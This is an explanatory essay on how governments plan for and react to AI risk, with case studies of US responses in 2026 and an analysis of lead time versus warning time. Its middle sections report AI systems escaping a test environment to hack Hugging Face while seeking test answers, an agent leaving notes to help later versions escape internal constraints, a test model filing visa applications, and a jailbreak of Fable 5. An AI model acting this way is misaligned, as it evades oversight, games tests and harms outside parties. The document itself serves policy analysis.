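# Government institutions for AI risk planning: drafting plans in advance and reacting to events

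## What it means for a government to plan for AI risk

Governments write most of their plans for floods, epidemics and power cuts before they happen. Planning for AI risk extends that practice to serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Officials work out which events they might face, who would take charge, what legal powers they would use, and which tools and people have to be in place beforehand. A government can instead improvise once something has happened. Planning is usually the job of a standing body, which is a permanent organisation with its own staff, budget and remit, or a task force, which is a temporary group of officials with a narrow job and usually a deadline.

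### Rules, contingency plans and reactive responses

Suppose an AI model running on rented servers breaks into a computer network shared by forty hospitals and starts locking patient records. For the first few hours, nobody can tell whether a criminal gang, or anyone at all, is directing it.

A preventive rule is in force before the attack. It might require developers to test their models for hacking ability before release, or hospitals to keep offline copies of their records. If the rule works, the attack never starts or does little damage. Companies and hospitals pay for these measures every year, even when nobody attacks them.

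Officials write a contingency plan just as early, but they carry it out only if a condition agreed in advance, called a trigger, is met. In the hospital case, the trigger might be that two hospitals report the same intrusion within a day and a technical agency judges that an AI model is behind it. A playbook then sets out who does what. One official takes charge, another calls the developer and the company renting out the servers, a lawyer already knows which statute allows the government to order a shutdown, and the health ministry tells other hospitals to disconnect. Until the trigger is met, the plan takes some government staff time and costs the companies little or nothing.

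A government that only reacts starts organizing its response when the event happens. The ministry gathers whichever staff are available, lawyers search for a statute they can use, and someone tries to find contact details for the developer. Officials may well end up taking the same measures that a plan would have contained, but they take them later, while hospitals are turning patients away.

The categories overlap. If the legislature responds to the attack by making offline backups compulsory, the law is both a reaction to that attack and a preventive measure against the next one. Reporting duties also fall on the border between categories. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama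 and colleagues (2025) credit the deadline with enabling a rapid emergency response by the state, but it does so only if the office that receives the report has a plan for what to do next.

Writers on AI risk use terms loosely, so a work on "emergency preparedness" can be largely about preventive rules. Zhang and colleagues, for example, compare prevention to fire-resistant building codes and mitigation to fire escapes, and say they care more about the building codes.

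How far a government can rely on improvising depends mostly on two lengths of time. Lead time is how long a measure takes to become usable once work on it starts. Warning time is the time between the first clear sign of an event and serious harm. A ministry can draft a public statement within the warning time of almost any emergency. A legislature could take a year to create a new legal power to shut off rented servers, but the hospitals have only hours. *Planning and Preparedness*, a short statement from the US policy research organisation RAND, presents the need to have crisis tools and plans long before the crisis as a common finding. This follows almost directly from the definitions for measures with long lead times, but not for quick ones.

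### Frontier models and the harms governments plan for

Most of this planning concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models in this group change constantly. Egan, Michaels and Withers describe the pace in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete programming tasks that take a person about five minutes, while GPT-5, released two and a half years later, could complete tasks that take two hours and seventeen minutes. A law needs a more precise definition than "most capable", so California's law defines a frontier model by the amount of computing power used to train it.

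*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) sorts the most serious threats into four classes, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. In a cyberattack, a model finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems, or lets a person with little skill do so. With biological weapons, a model could give expert help to someone who would otherwise fail to make or spread a pathogen. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, though the test measures knowledge and doesn't include hands-on lab work.

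Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and is hard or impossible to bring back under control. If a model escapes its test environment and engineers then shut it down, the incident meets only the first part of that definition. A seizure of power, which Mengesha and colleagues call power concentration, would mean a small group using AI to take or hold power that it could not otherwise keep.

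Official lists of AI risks agree far more on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control than on seizure of power. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, covers those three and a fourth category, harmful manipulation of human behaviour. The risk report that the White House's AI task force commissioned in October 2026 will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Neither list has a heading for seizure of power. One likely reason is that the people plotting it might work in the government that holds the plan.

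### Why AI strains ordinary planning

AI risk planners lack three advantages that a flood agency has: it owns its river gauges, it has decades of records, and its river behaves much the same from year to year.

A handful of companies hold much of the knowledge that governments need to plan for AI risk. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet came out of military research, but private firms have built modern AI almost from the start. According to Egan and colleagues, the private sector owns nearly 94 percent of the AI computing power in the United States. They call this "a public problem in private hands" because the government has the duty to protect national security while the companies have the technical expertise. Companies also depend on governments, since only governments hold the classified knowledge of weapons needed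 to judge some of the dangers. Officials see unreleased models largely because companies let them. In May 2026 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Egan and colleagues write that one developer reportedly received legal advice against helping the government with weapons-related assessments, because of possible liability and regulation.

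Models also change faster than governments make policy. A US federal regulation typically takes two to three years from proposal to final implementation. Even a quicker process, the AI Action Plan that President Trump ordered in January 2025, took 180 days, and in that time the length of programming task that the best models could complete nearly tripled. This gap is the core of Egan and colleagues' case against waiting. Some developments also cannot be reversed. If a developer openly releases the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up a trained system), anyone can copy them, and no later rule will get them back.

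Expert timelines for AI also differ by orders of magnitude, as Mengesha and colleagues note. Some forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. In 2022, a group of domain experts and forecasters put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad at between 2.3 and 8.6 percent, and a Google system did it in July 2025. Most virologists in one survey expected no model to beat a top virology team before 2030, yet o3 matched top-tier virologists in 2025. Egan and colleagues also worry about the opposite mistake. They cite the open letter of early 2023, in which more than 1,000 technology leaders asked for a pause on training models larger than GPT-4. In their view, halting development because of such early concerns would have cost the United States major breakthroughs.

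This spread of opinion is a practical problem because governments normally start from a risk register, an official list of threats ranked by likelihood and impact. A likelihood rating means very little when competent people's estimates of the timing differ a hundredfold.

### The main bodies

The United States has a standing body for testing AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department, and evaluates frontier models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and NIST's official description of the center is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The tasks listed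 there are testing, guidelines, voluntary standards, coordination on evaluation methods and representing US interests abroad, but not drafting response plans.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the EU AI Office are also standing bodies. UK AISI tests frontier models and researches their risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given it early access to their flagship models. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, so it has legal powers over developers that CAISI lacks.

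China's emergency management system consists of laws, plans and agencies that long predate concerns about AI. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four stages: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. In February 2025, the National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September, a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services, which sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Among the countries described here, China has, on paper, most explicitly included AI in its general emergency planning. Zhang and colleagues caution that China's existing AI safety measures mostly address harmful content and ordinary security failures, and much less catastrophe.

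President Trump announced the US Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries. It must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). One of its projects, a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks, could outlast that deadline.

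### From the first safety institutes to three capacities

CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration restructured and renamed it in June 2025. A government can learn from testing what a model can do, but not what anyone should do about a bad result. The literature on AI emergency preparedness developed to address that question.

In July 2024, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) published *AI Emergency Preparedness*, an early full treatment of the subject. They defined preparedness as efforts to predict, detect or prevent time-sensitive emergencies related to AI, and they borrowed their method from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare without knowing the form or date of the threat. They considered three scenarios (loss of control, theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign actor, and users bypassing a model's safeguards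 to develop biological weapons) and asked how the federal government would notice each one, what it could do, and where it would fall short. The gaps they found were often mundane. In the loss-of-control scenario, some of the company's own staff are alarmed but don't know whom to contact in government or whether anyone would take them seriously. One of the paper's ten recommendations is therefore a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. Others are a dedicated preparedness unit, written plans with triggers, and regular drills. Wasil and colleagues say the scenarios are illustrations and don't show how likely such emergencies are, but they argue that a plausible threat is enough to justify a plan.

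Two months later, an international group of AI experts, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, called on governments to set up institutions for emergency preparedness. In 2025, RAND and the research group Apollo Research each published work on preparing for loss of control, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) cites both.

The CNAS report of November 2025 groups these pieces into three capacities that a government needs. Situational awareness is the ability to detect and understand new AI capabilities and risks. Policy agility is the ability to change rules quickly when a risk emerges. Incident response is the ability to contain an AI incident and learn from it. In the hospital case, situational awareness means officials already knew from testing that models of this class could break into such a network. With policy agility, the government could have tightened the rules on releasing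 such models as soon as the test results came in, before any hospital was hit. Incident response covers the hours after the records lock.

Egan and colleagues pair each of the last two with a different document. An incident response playbook sets out how responders should contain an attack under way. A policy playbook lists the legal powers and other levers available if a given capability or risk appears, and the decision-makers who must be told. A policy playbook is thus a contingency plan that may contain a preventive rule, drafted early and held until evidence justifies it. That suits CNAS's aim of preparing without regulating on speculation, and it gives a government that dislikes regulation a reason to plan anyway. This approach also assumes that officials will recognise the evidence when it arrives and act on it.

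An amendment submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 would have a federal department write preparedness plans for acute AI crises, including how it would coordinate with AI developers and the operators of large computing clusters. Mengesha and colleagues inventoried what governments already had that August and found mostly testing institutes, safety frameworks for developers, incident-reporting duties and updated risk registers, with some incident-response plans. They suggest checking these measures by imagining that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented cloud computers today, and asking who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what law would let that agency stop it.

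## How the United States responded to AI events in 2026

American officials faced real versions of those questions before Mengesha and colleagues wrote them down. Between April and July 2026, they dealt with a model that was unusually good at hacking, a reported hole in its successor's safeguards, and a break-in that two OpenAI models carried out on their own. No plan for any of these events is public. But in June, officials had a legal power ready that worked very fast.

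### The response to Mythos in April

Anthropic released Claude Mythos in April. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a significant jump in the ability of AI models to carry out large cyberattacks on their own. Within days, the White House hastily formed an interagency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Only some agencies got access to the model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose job is to defend the country's critical infrastructure, still had none weeks after the release.

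A government can improvise a meeting with bank chiefs with little more than phone calls. Arranging access to a model takes longer, because someone has to agree terms with the developer and the agency needs staff who can use the model. The delay also hampered defense. A model that can help attackers find weaknesses can also help the people who have to repair them, and CISA went without that help while other agencies had it.

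IFP says officials had more than a year of warning that models were nearing this threshold. IFP was arguing for a larger CAISI budget, and it doesn't report what the interagency group decided. So its account is decent evidence that the government had not settled who would get access, but it doesn't show that anyone was harmed as a result.

CAISI's May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI eased part of the access problem, but they did not settle which other agencies should see a dangerous model or how soon.

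### Executive Order 14409

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI oversight in May. He called off the ceremony because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday reported, and signed a lighter version less than two weeks later, on 2 June. The signed version, Executive Order 14409, gives the government 30 days to review a new model, down from 90 in the earlier draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

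The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the procedure. The National Security Agency and several other bodies develop a classified test of what a model can do in cyber operations. If the test shows serious enough capabilities, the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine it before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Agencies had until 1 August to define the category and set up the framework.

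The order also required a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws to be set up by 2 July. According to the text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, its work includes confirming that reported flaws are real and coordinating the patches. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and the order relies on funds that agencies already have.

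The Congressional Research Service warns that reviewers could miss a dangerous model if a major developer does not take part, if agencies define the covered category too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the problem. Even so, the plan was the year's clearest attempt to settle a procedure before an event, though it dealt with the period before release. None of the tasks that the Congressional Research Service lists covers what an agency should do when someone finds a serious weakness in a model that is already on sale. Ten days after the signing, the government believed it had such a case.

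### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and UK AISI helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

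The government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and supplier of its computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

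The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

### The legal basis

Export controls allow the Commerce Department to require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. Under the same rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, without the public comment period that a new regulation needs. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

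The government did not publish the June letter, so outside lawyers at first had to guess its legal grounds. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, pointed to a power that Commerce uses against exports that may help someone build weapons of mass destruction. According to a briefing from the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter instead cited two other powers. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

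The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, though the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the same bureau has controlled exports of encryption tools for decades. The department also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

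Rozenshtein, a law professor, still considers the legal framework plausible on its face. Information that helps someone develop or use a controlled cyberweapon may itself be controlled, so some of a model's answers could arguably count as exports. On that reading, a ban on all foreign access makes sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

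### What each side said, and how the dispute ended

The fullest account of the government's reasons came from David Sacks, who had by then left his job as White House AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Sacks described the weakness as serious enough to make a cyberweapon work, and the export control as a reluctant last resort. If that account is right, the shutdown gave officials what they had originally asked for, and export law was the quickest way to get it that appeared lawful.

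Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company complied but objected to recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

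The two sides disagreed mainly about how much the jailbreak let an attacker do that was not possible before. Anthropic later tested this and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models found the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. CAISI also tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both the original and revised versions were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these findings, but others can run most of the same models to check them, and the government offered no public evidence to the contrary when it imposed the order. Based on the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument.

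Commentators asked why the government had singled out Anthropic. The Defense Department had declared the company a supply chain risk in February, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. This does not prove that officials were punishing Anthropic, but they had published no standard for when they would act, so outsiders could not tell whether they would have treated another developer the same way.

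The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often than before.

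Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. In its own, longer list of commitments, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to its most advanced models, staff to work beside government testers, and a share of its computing power for government research. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* says the department "strong-armed" the company into changing its safety protocols. Under pressure, one developer had given officials much of the access that the executive order had made voluntary.

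The effects spread beyond Anthropic almost at once. On 26 June another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and had shared the partners' names with the government. The framework for such releases was not due for another five weeks.

### The missing playbook

The day after the shutdown, Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press argued in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* that the government had no binding framework or clear process but was willing to shut down a model that people were already using. Companies and allied governments, Hendrix argued, could not predict when that might happen again. Hendrix thought the White House had improvised its response to what appeared to be the first real test of how to handle a frontier model's risks.

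Some of the missing parts had existed in another form under President Biden. His 2023 order on AI included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect developers' safety test results on powerful models, but Trump rescinded the order at the start of his second term. The Congressional Research Service notes that certain tasks in the June 2026 order resemble ones in Biden's. Officials were rebuilding part of the older system when they received the Amazon report.

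Anthropic observed afterwards that developers also had no common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on one. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four questions: how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's own account of the tests, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored very low on the first question. Such a scale would have given officials specific things to check before they sent the letter, though it could not have settled whether Sacks or the company was right.

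Hendrix also described how some allied governments, which were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their critical systems, lost it overnight. A week earlier, Trump had signed a memorandum telling US national security agencies to ensure that no company could cut off an AI system they depend on. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a country relying on others for its technology is "a nation that can be unplugged overnight". A plan that listed the model's foreign users would have shown officials in advance that security and alliance commitments conflicted, though it would not have removed the conflict.

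### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a test of hacking ability and went looking for the answers, though nobody had instructed them to do so. OpenAI had not yet released one of the models to the public.

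Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion, cancelled the stolen credentials, fixed the weaknesses and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI seems not to have noticed for about a week. The available evidence suggests that it learned what its models had done when Hugging Face publicly described the attack, according to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026). The models did little damage, reaching some internal datasets and service credentials.

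CNAS published its account six days after OpenAI's disclosure. The account gives no date for when OpenAI first told a federal agency, and it mentions no order, inspection or other federal measure in response. This is weak evidence that the government did nothing, since officials may have acted in private. Still, the publicly known response differed sharply from the one in June, when the government forced a product off the market over a jailbreak that, in published tests, added little to what attackers could already do. This time a model acting without instructions had actually broken in, and the two companies did all of the containment on record.

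Executive Order 14409 would not have caught this event, because its review covers models nearing release and one of the models involved was still internal. CNAS says the government had no oversight of such models' capabilities, and national security experts had no established channel for assessing them. It recommended extending the order to internal models and requiring companies to report incidents, which a June bill in Congress had already proposed. Companies have more reason to disclose an incident when it harms an outsider than when a model misbehaves only on their own servers. One OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company.

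Reuters reported another case at OpenAI, in which an agent had left notes in the company's infrastructure, apparently to tell later versions of itself how to escape internal constraints. According to CNAS, it is unclear whether the notes were connected to the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI and other AI firms later disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). A government that depends on these disclosures can lose all of its warning time before it learns of a breakout. The US government turned to this problem in the autumn.

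### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By early September the government had a framework for the voluntary reviews under the June order but had kept the text confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, asked the president to publish it. Only the agencies and developers who had seen the framework could plan around it.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump has called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

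Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later, partly to put the accord into practice. According to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026), the force's chair, Jay Clayton, may allow industry leaders to set up their own body for safety and security standards. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the president said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies.

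The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which set the 120-day deadline at 12 February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that members asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for the risk report. Clayton and the national cyber director took charge of a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and vice chair, took on the early-warning system for incidents at AI companies.

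Stan reported that the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week the task force's leaders told AI companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. The warning relied on a voluntary accord, and perhaps also on the companies remembering what Commerce had done to Anthropic in June.

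On 6 November the Justice Department launched its own unit with almost the same name, the Super Intelligence Task Force. Its job is to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", according to *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026).

Clayton's group met again on 12 November. Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, which were still unfinished more than three months after the Hugging Face disclosure. Members also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical firms to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law already gave businesses some protection for sharing such information, but The Express Tribune noted that the law was due to expire in December.

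In early December the task force had about ten weeks left. The jobs it has announced are a risk assessment, a reporting system and the follow-up to the accord. These should help officials learn of the next event sooner, but none of them is a playbook for responding to it.

### The case for improvising

Officials who defend the June response can point to its speed. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic launched the models, and the company switched them off within hours of receiving the letter. An ordinary regulation would have taken years, and waiting for a finished framework would have delayed action until at least August. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said, acting quickly could have mattered a great deal.

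The order was also reversible. Commerce first exempted trusted users, then lifted the controls after reviewing the risks with the company. Mayer Brown criticizes the legal reasoning but says that the department used the tools it had and that this leaves room for more tailored controls later. One option it mentions is a published control with technical thresholds, so that all developers would know what level of capability concerns the government.

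Improvising also keeps a government from committing to a plan for the wrong danger. In the spring, officials worried about people using models to hack, and they focused the June order on models nearing release. In the July break-in, OpenAI was still testing the model in-house, and no human attacker was directing it. More planning of the same kind in May might well have produced a longer document that still didn't cover such a case.

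Nobody can know what a plan drafted in advance would have achieved. Better-prepared officials might have checked the Amazon report against other models and left Fable 5 alone, or they might have followed a badly written trigger in the plan and shut it down anyway. The case for the suspension is also uncertain, because nobody can show that it prevented any attacks.

The quick response was only partly improvised. Officials already had the legal power to act under a statute that Congress had passed in 2018, and Commerce had used the same type of letter with chip exporters. But they had to make up the threshold for using that power, the exemptions and the conditions for lifting the order, which took most of the 18 days between the order and its withdrawal.

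The table separates what officials could draw on from what they had to work out at the time. The costs are only those on public record.

| Decision | Settled beforehand | Improvised | How long it took | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to Mythos, April | Agencies' general duties, such as CISA's for critical infrastructure | The interagency group, the bank meeting, and who got access | Days to convene people; CISA still had no access after weeks | CISA went without a useful defensive tool |
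| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with developers | A 30-day review, with the definition of covered models left for later | About two months after Mythos, plus 60 days for the framework | No new funding; officials' time |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | The 2018 export control law and "is informed" letters | The threshold for acting, and the use of export law against access to a model | Three days from launch to order, then hours to shutdown | All users lost Fable 5 for about 19 days; allies lost a defensive tool; a customer sued |
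| End of the suspension, 30 June | No published conditions | Exemptions, a new filter and terms agreed with one company | 18 days from the order | More refusals of harmless requests; staff and computing power pledged to the government |
| Response to the Hugging Face break-in, July | Ordinary reporting to law enforcement | Containment by the victim; no federal measure on public record | About a week before OpenAI knew | Exposure of some internal data and credentials |
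| Accord and Super Intelligence Force, September and October | The confidential review framework | The accord's terms, the task force and a reporting system | More than two months after the break-in; final report due in February 2027 | Officials' time; no binding duties on companies |

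## How a plan drafted in advance changes the response

In June 2026 the Commerce Department could cut off access to Fable 5 within hours because it relied on a statute Congress had passed eight years earlier. If legislators had started writing that statute when the Amazon report arrived, the dispute would have ended before they held a hearing. Much of the case for planning is that legislation can take longer than the events it is meant to address. The rest concerns how people argue about a measure before they need it.

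### Lead time, warning time and head start

A measure is usable only if its lead time (L) is no longer than the warning time (W) plus any head start (H), or L ≤ W + H. The head start is the time officials have already spent working on the measure when the first clear sign of trouble appears.

Suppose a government learns that criminals are adapting an AI model to attack power grids and that it has three weeks before they strike. Officials want a legal order that makes server companies cut off anyone running the model. They need technical staff with security clearances to identify the servers it is running on. They also want a backup communications network so that ministries and grid operators can reach each other if the power fails. The lead times in the table are invented.

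| Measure | Lead time | If work starts at the first warning | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft legal order | 2 weeks | Ready with a week to spare | None |
| Vetted technical staff | 9 months | About 36 weeks late | About 36 weeks |
| Backup communications | 2 years | About 101 weeks late | About 101 weeks |

A government that starts all three on the day of the warning would get only the order in time. The order would be valid but wouldn't name the data centre, because the people who should tell the lawyers which servers to name wouldn't have clearances until eight months after the attack.

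Planners can start preparing without knowing the warning time precisely, because even three months is too short to put the staff and the network in place without a head start. The warning time matters more for the legal order. Lawyers can't draft one from nothing in three days, but they can meet that deadline if they wrote a template last year and need only a day to fill in the details.

Writing a plan gives no head start on hiring or construction. If the plan calls for vetted staff but nobody recruits them, the head start (H) for that row is still zero.

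*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players acted as senior US security officials. The players first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Many players thought current capabilities would not be enough. They wanted a detailed plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and people who could analyse an AI system quickly, neither of which a government could put in place in a week.

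These wishes are weak evidence that a plan would have changed the outcome, because the designers ran the exercise partly to collect them. A more useful result is that players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. A playbook that assumed one culprit would have been wrong for the others.

### What else changes when officials draft early

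Lawyers who have to draft an order in an afternoon can only pick the least bad statute and risk a lawsuit. If they have a month, they can look for reasons why the order might fail. They might find, for example, that their own department once published an opinion that conflicts with it, as Commerce had on remote access to software before the June order. They can then choose another power or ask the legislature for a clearer one.

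Early drafting also lets officials compare options while they can still change their minds easily. Before an event, a ministry can consider whether to suspend a model for everyone, suspend it for some users, or make the developer block certain requests. Once a minister has demanded a shutdown and the company has publicly refused, either side loses face by moving to a middle option.

Fair rules are also easier to agree on before anyone is to blame. Before an incident, the developer, the testing body and the ministry don't know which of them will have missed something, so all of them have some reason to accept a rule such as one requiring computer logs to be preserved and handed over. Afterwards, one of them knows that the logs will embarrass it, and its lawyers will advise it to say little.

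This argument from incentives is limited because agencies usually know in advance which of them would lose authority under a given plan, and developers know that they would receive the orders. Drafting early should therefore do more to help them agree on sharing evidence than on who takes charge.

### Decisions under stress

Research on emergencies gives another reason to settle some choices beforehand. *Group processes and interoperability*, a study of the UK's response to Covid-19, describes earlier work on why commanders struggle to decide. They may cope badly with time pressure, have too much or too little information, avoid decisions when the risks are unclear, or worry about being held accountable for the result. Some end up in "decision inertia", going back and forth over whether acting or doing nothing would cause more harm.

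An agreed trigger helps because officials have already weighed the harms involved. It also means that a duty officer who follows an approved plan does not bear sole responsibility for the decision. In laboratory experiments, people under stress tend to choose an answer before they have looked at all the options, which is another reason to plan in advance. But time pressure can also push people to take important actions they would otherwise put off.

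*Decision-Making in Public Health Crises*, a 2026 review, includes a study of a mass-casualty terrorist attack in which commanders made most of their critical decisions in the first 30 minutes. Their uncertainty peaked after those decisions, and they had to adjust later. The study relied partly on people's memories, which may have made events seem tidier than they were.

This suggests that planners should settle the first steps in detail and set a time to reconsider them. An official who keeps following those steps after the facts have changed may do worse than someone with no plan. The evidence comes mainly from commanders handling fast-moving emergencies, so it may apply less well to ministers who have three weeks and a large staff.

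### Policy windows

A playbook that uses existing powers needs only someone to carry it out, but a plan that requires a new law or budget also needs political support. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of when that support appears. In 1984 he described US federal policymaking as three separate streams: the problems that catch officials' attention, the solutions that specialists are working on, and the politics that give leaders a motive and an opportunity to act.

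Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that major change usually requires a brief "window of opportunity" in which the problem, policy and politics streams come together. Attention can shift to a new problem overnight, but specialists need much longer to develop a solution that is workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who must vote for it. Most windows close before anyone uses them, so advocates prepare their proposals first and, in Kingdon's words, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

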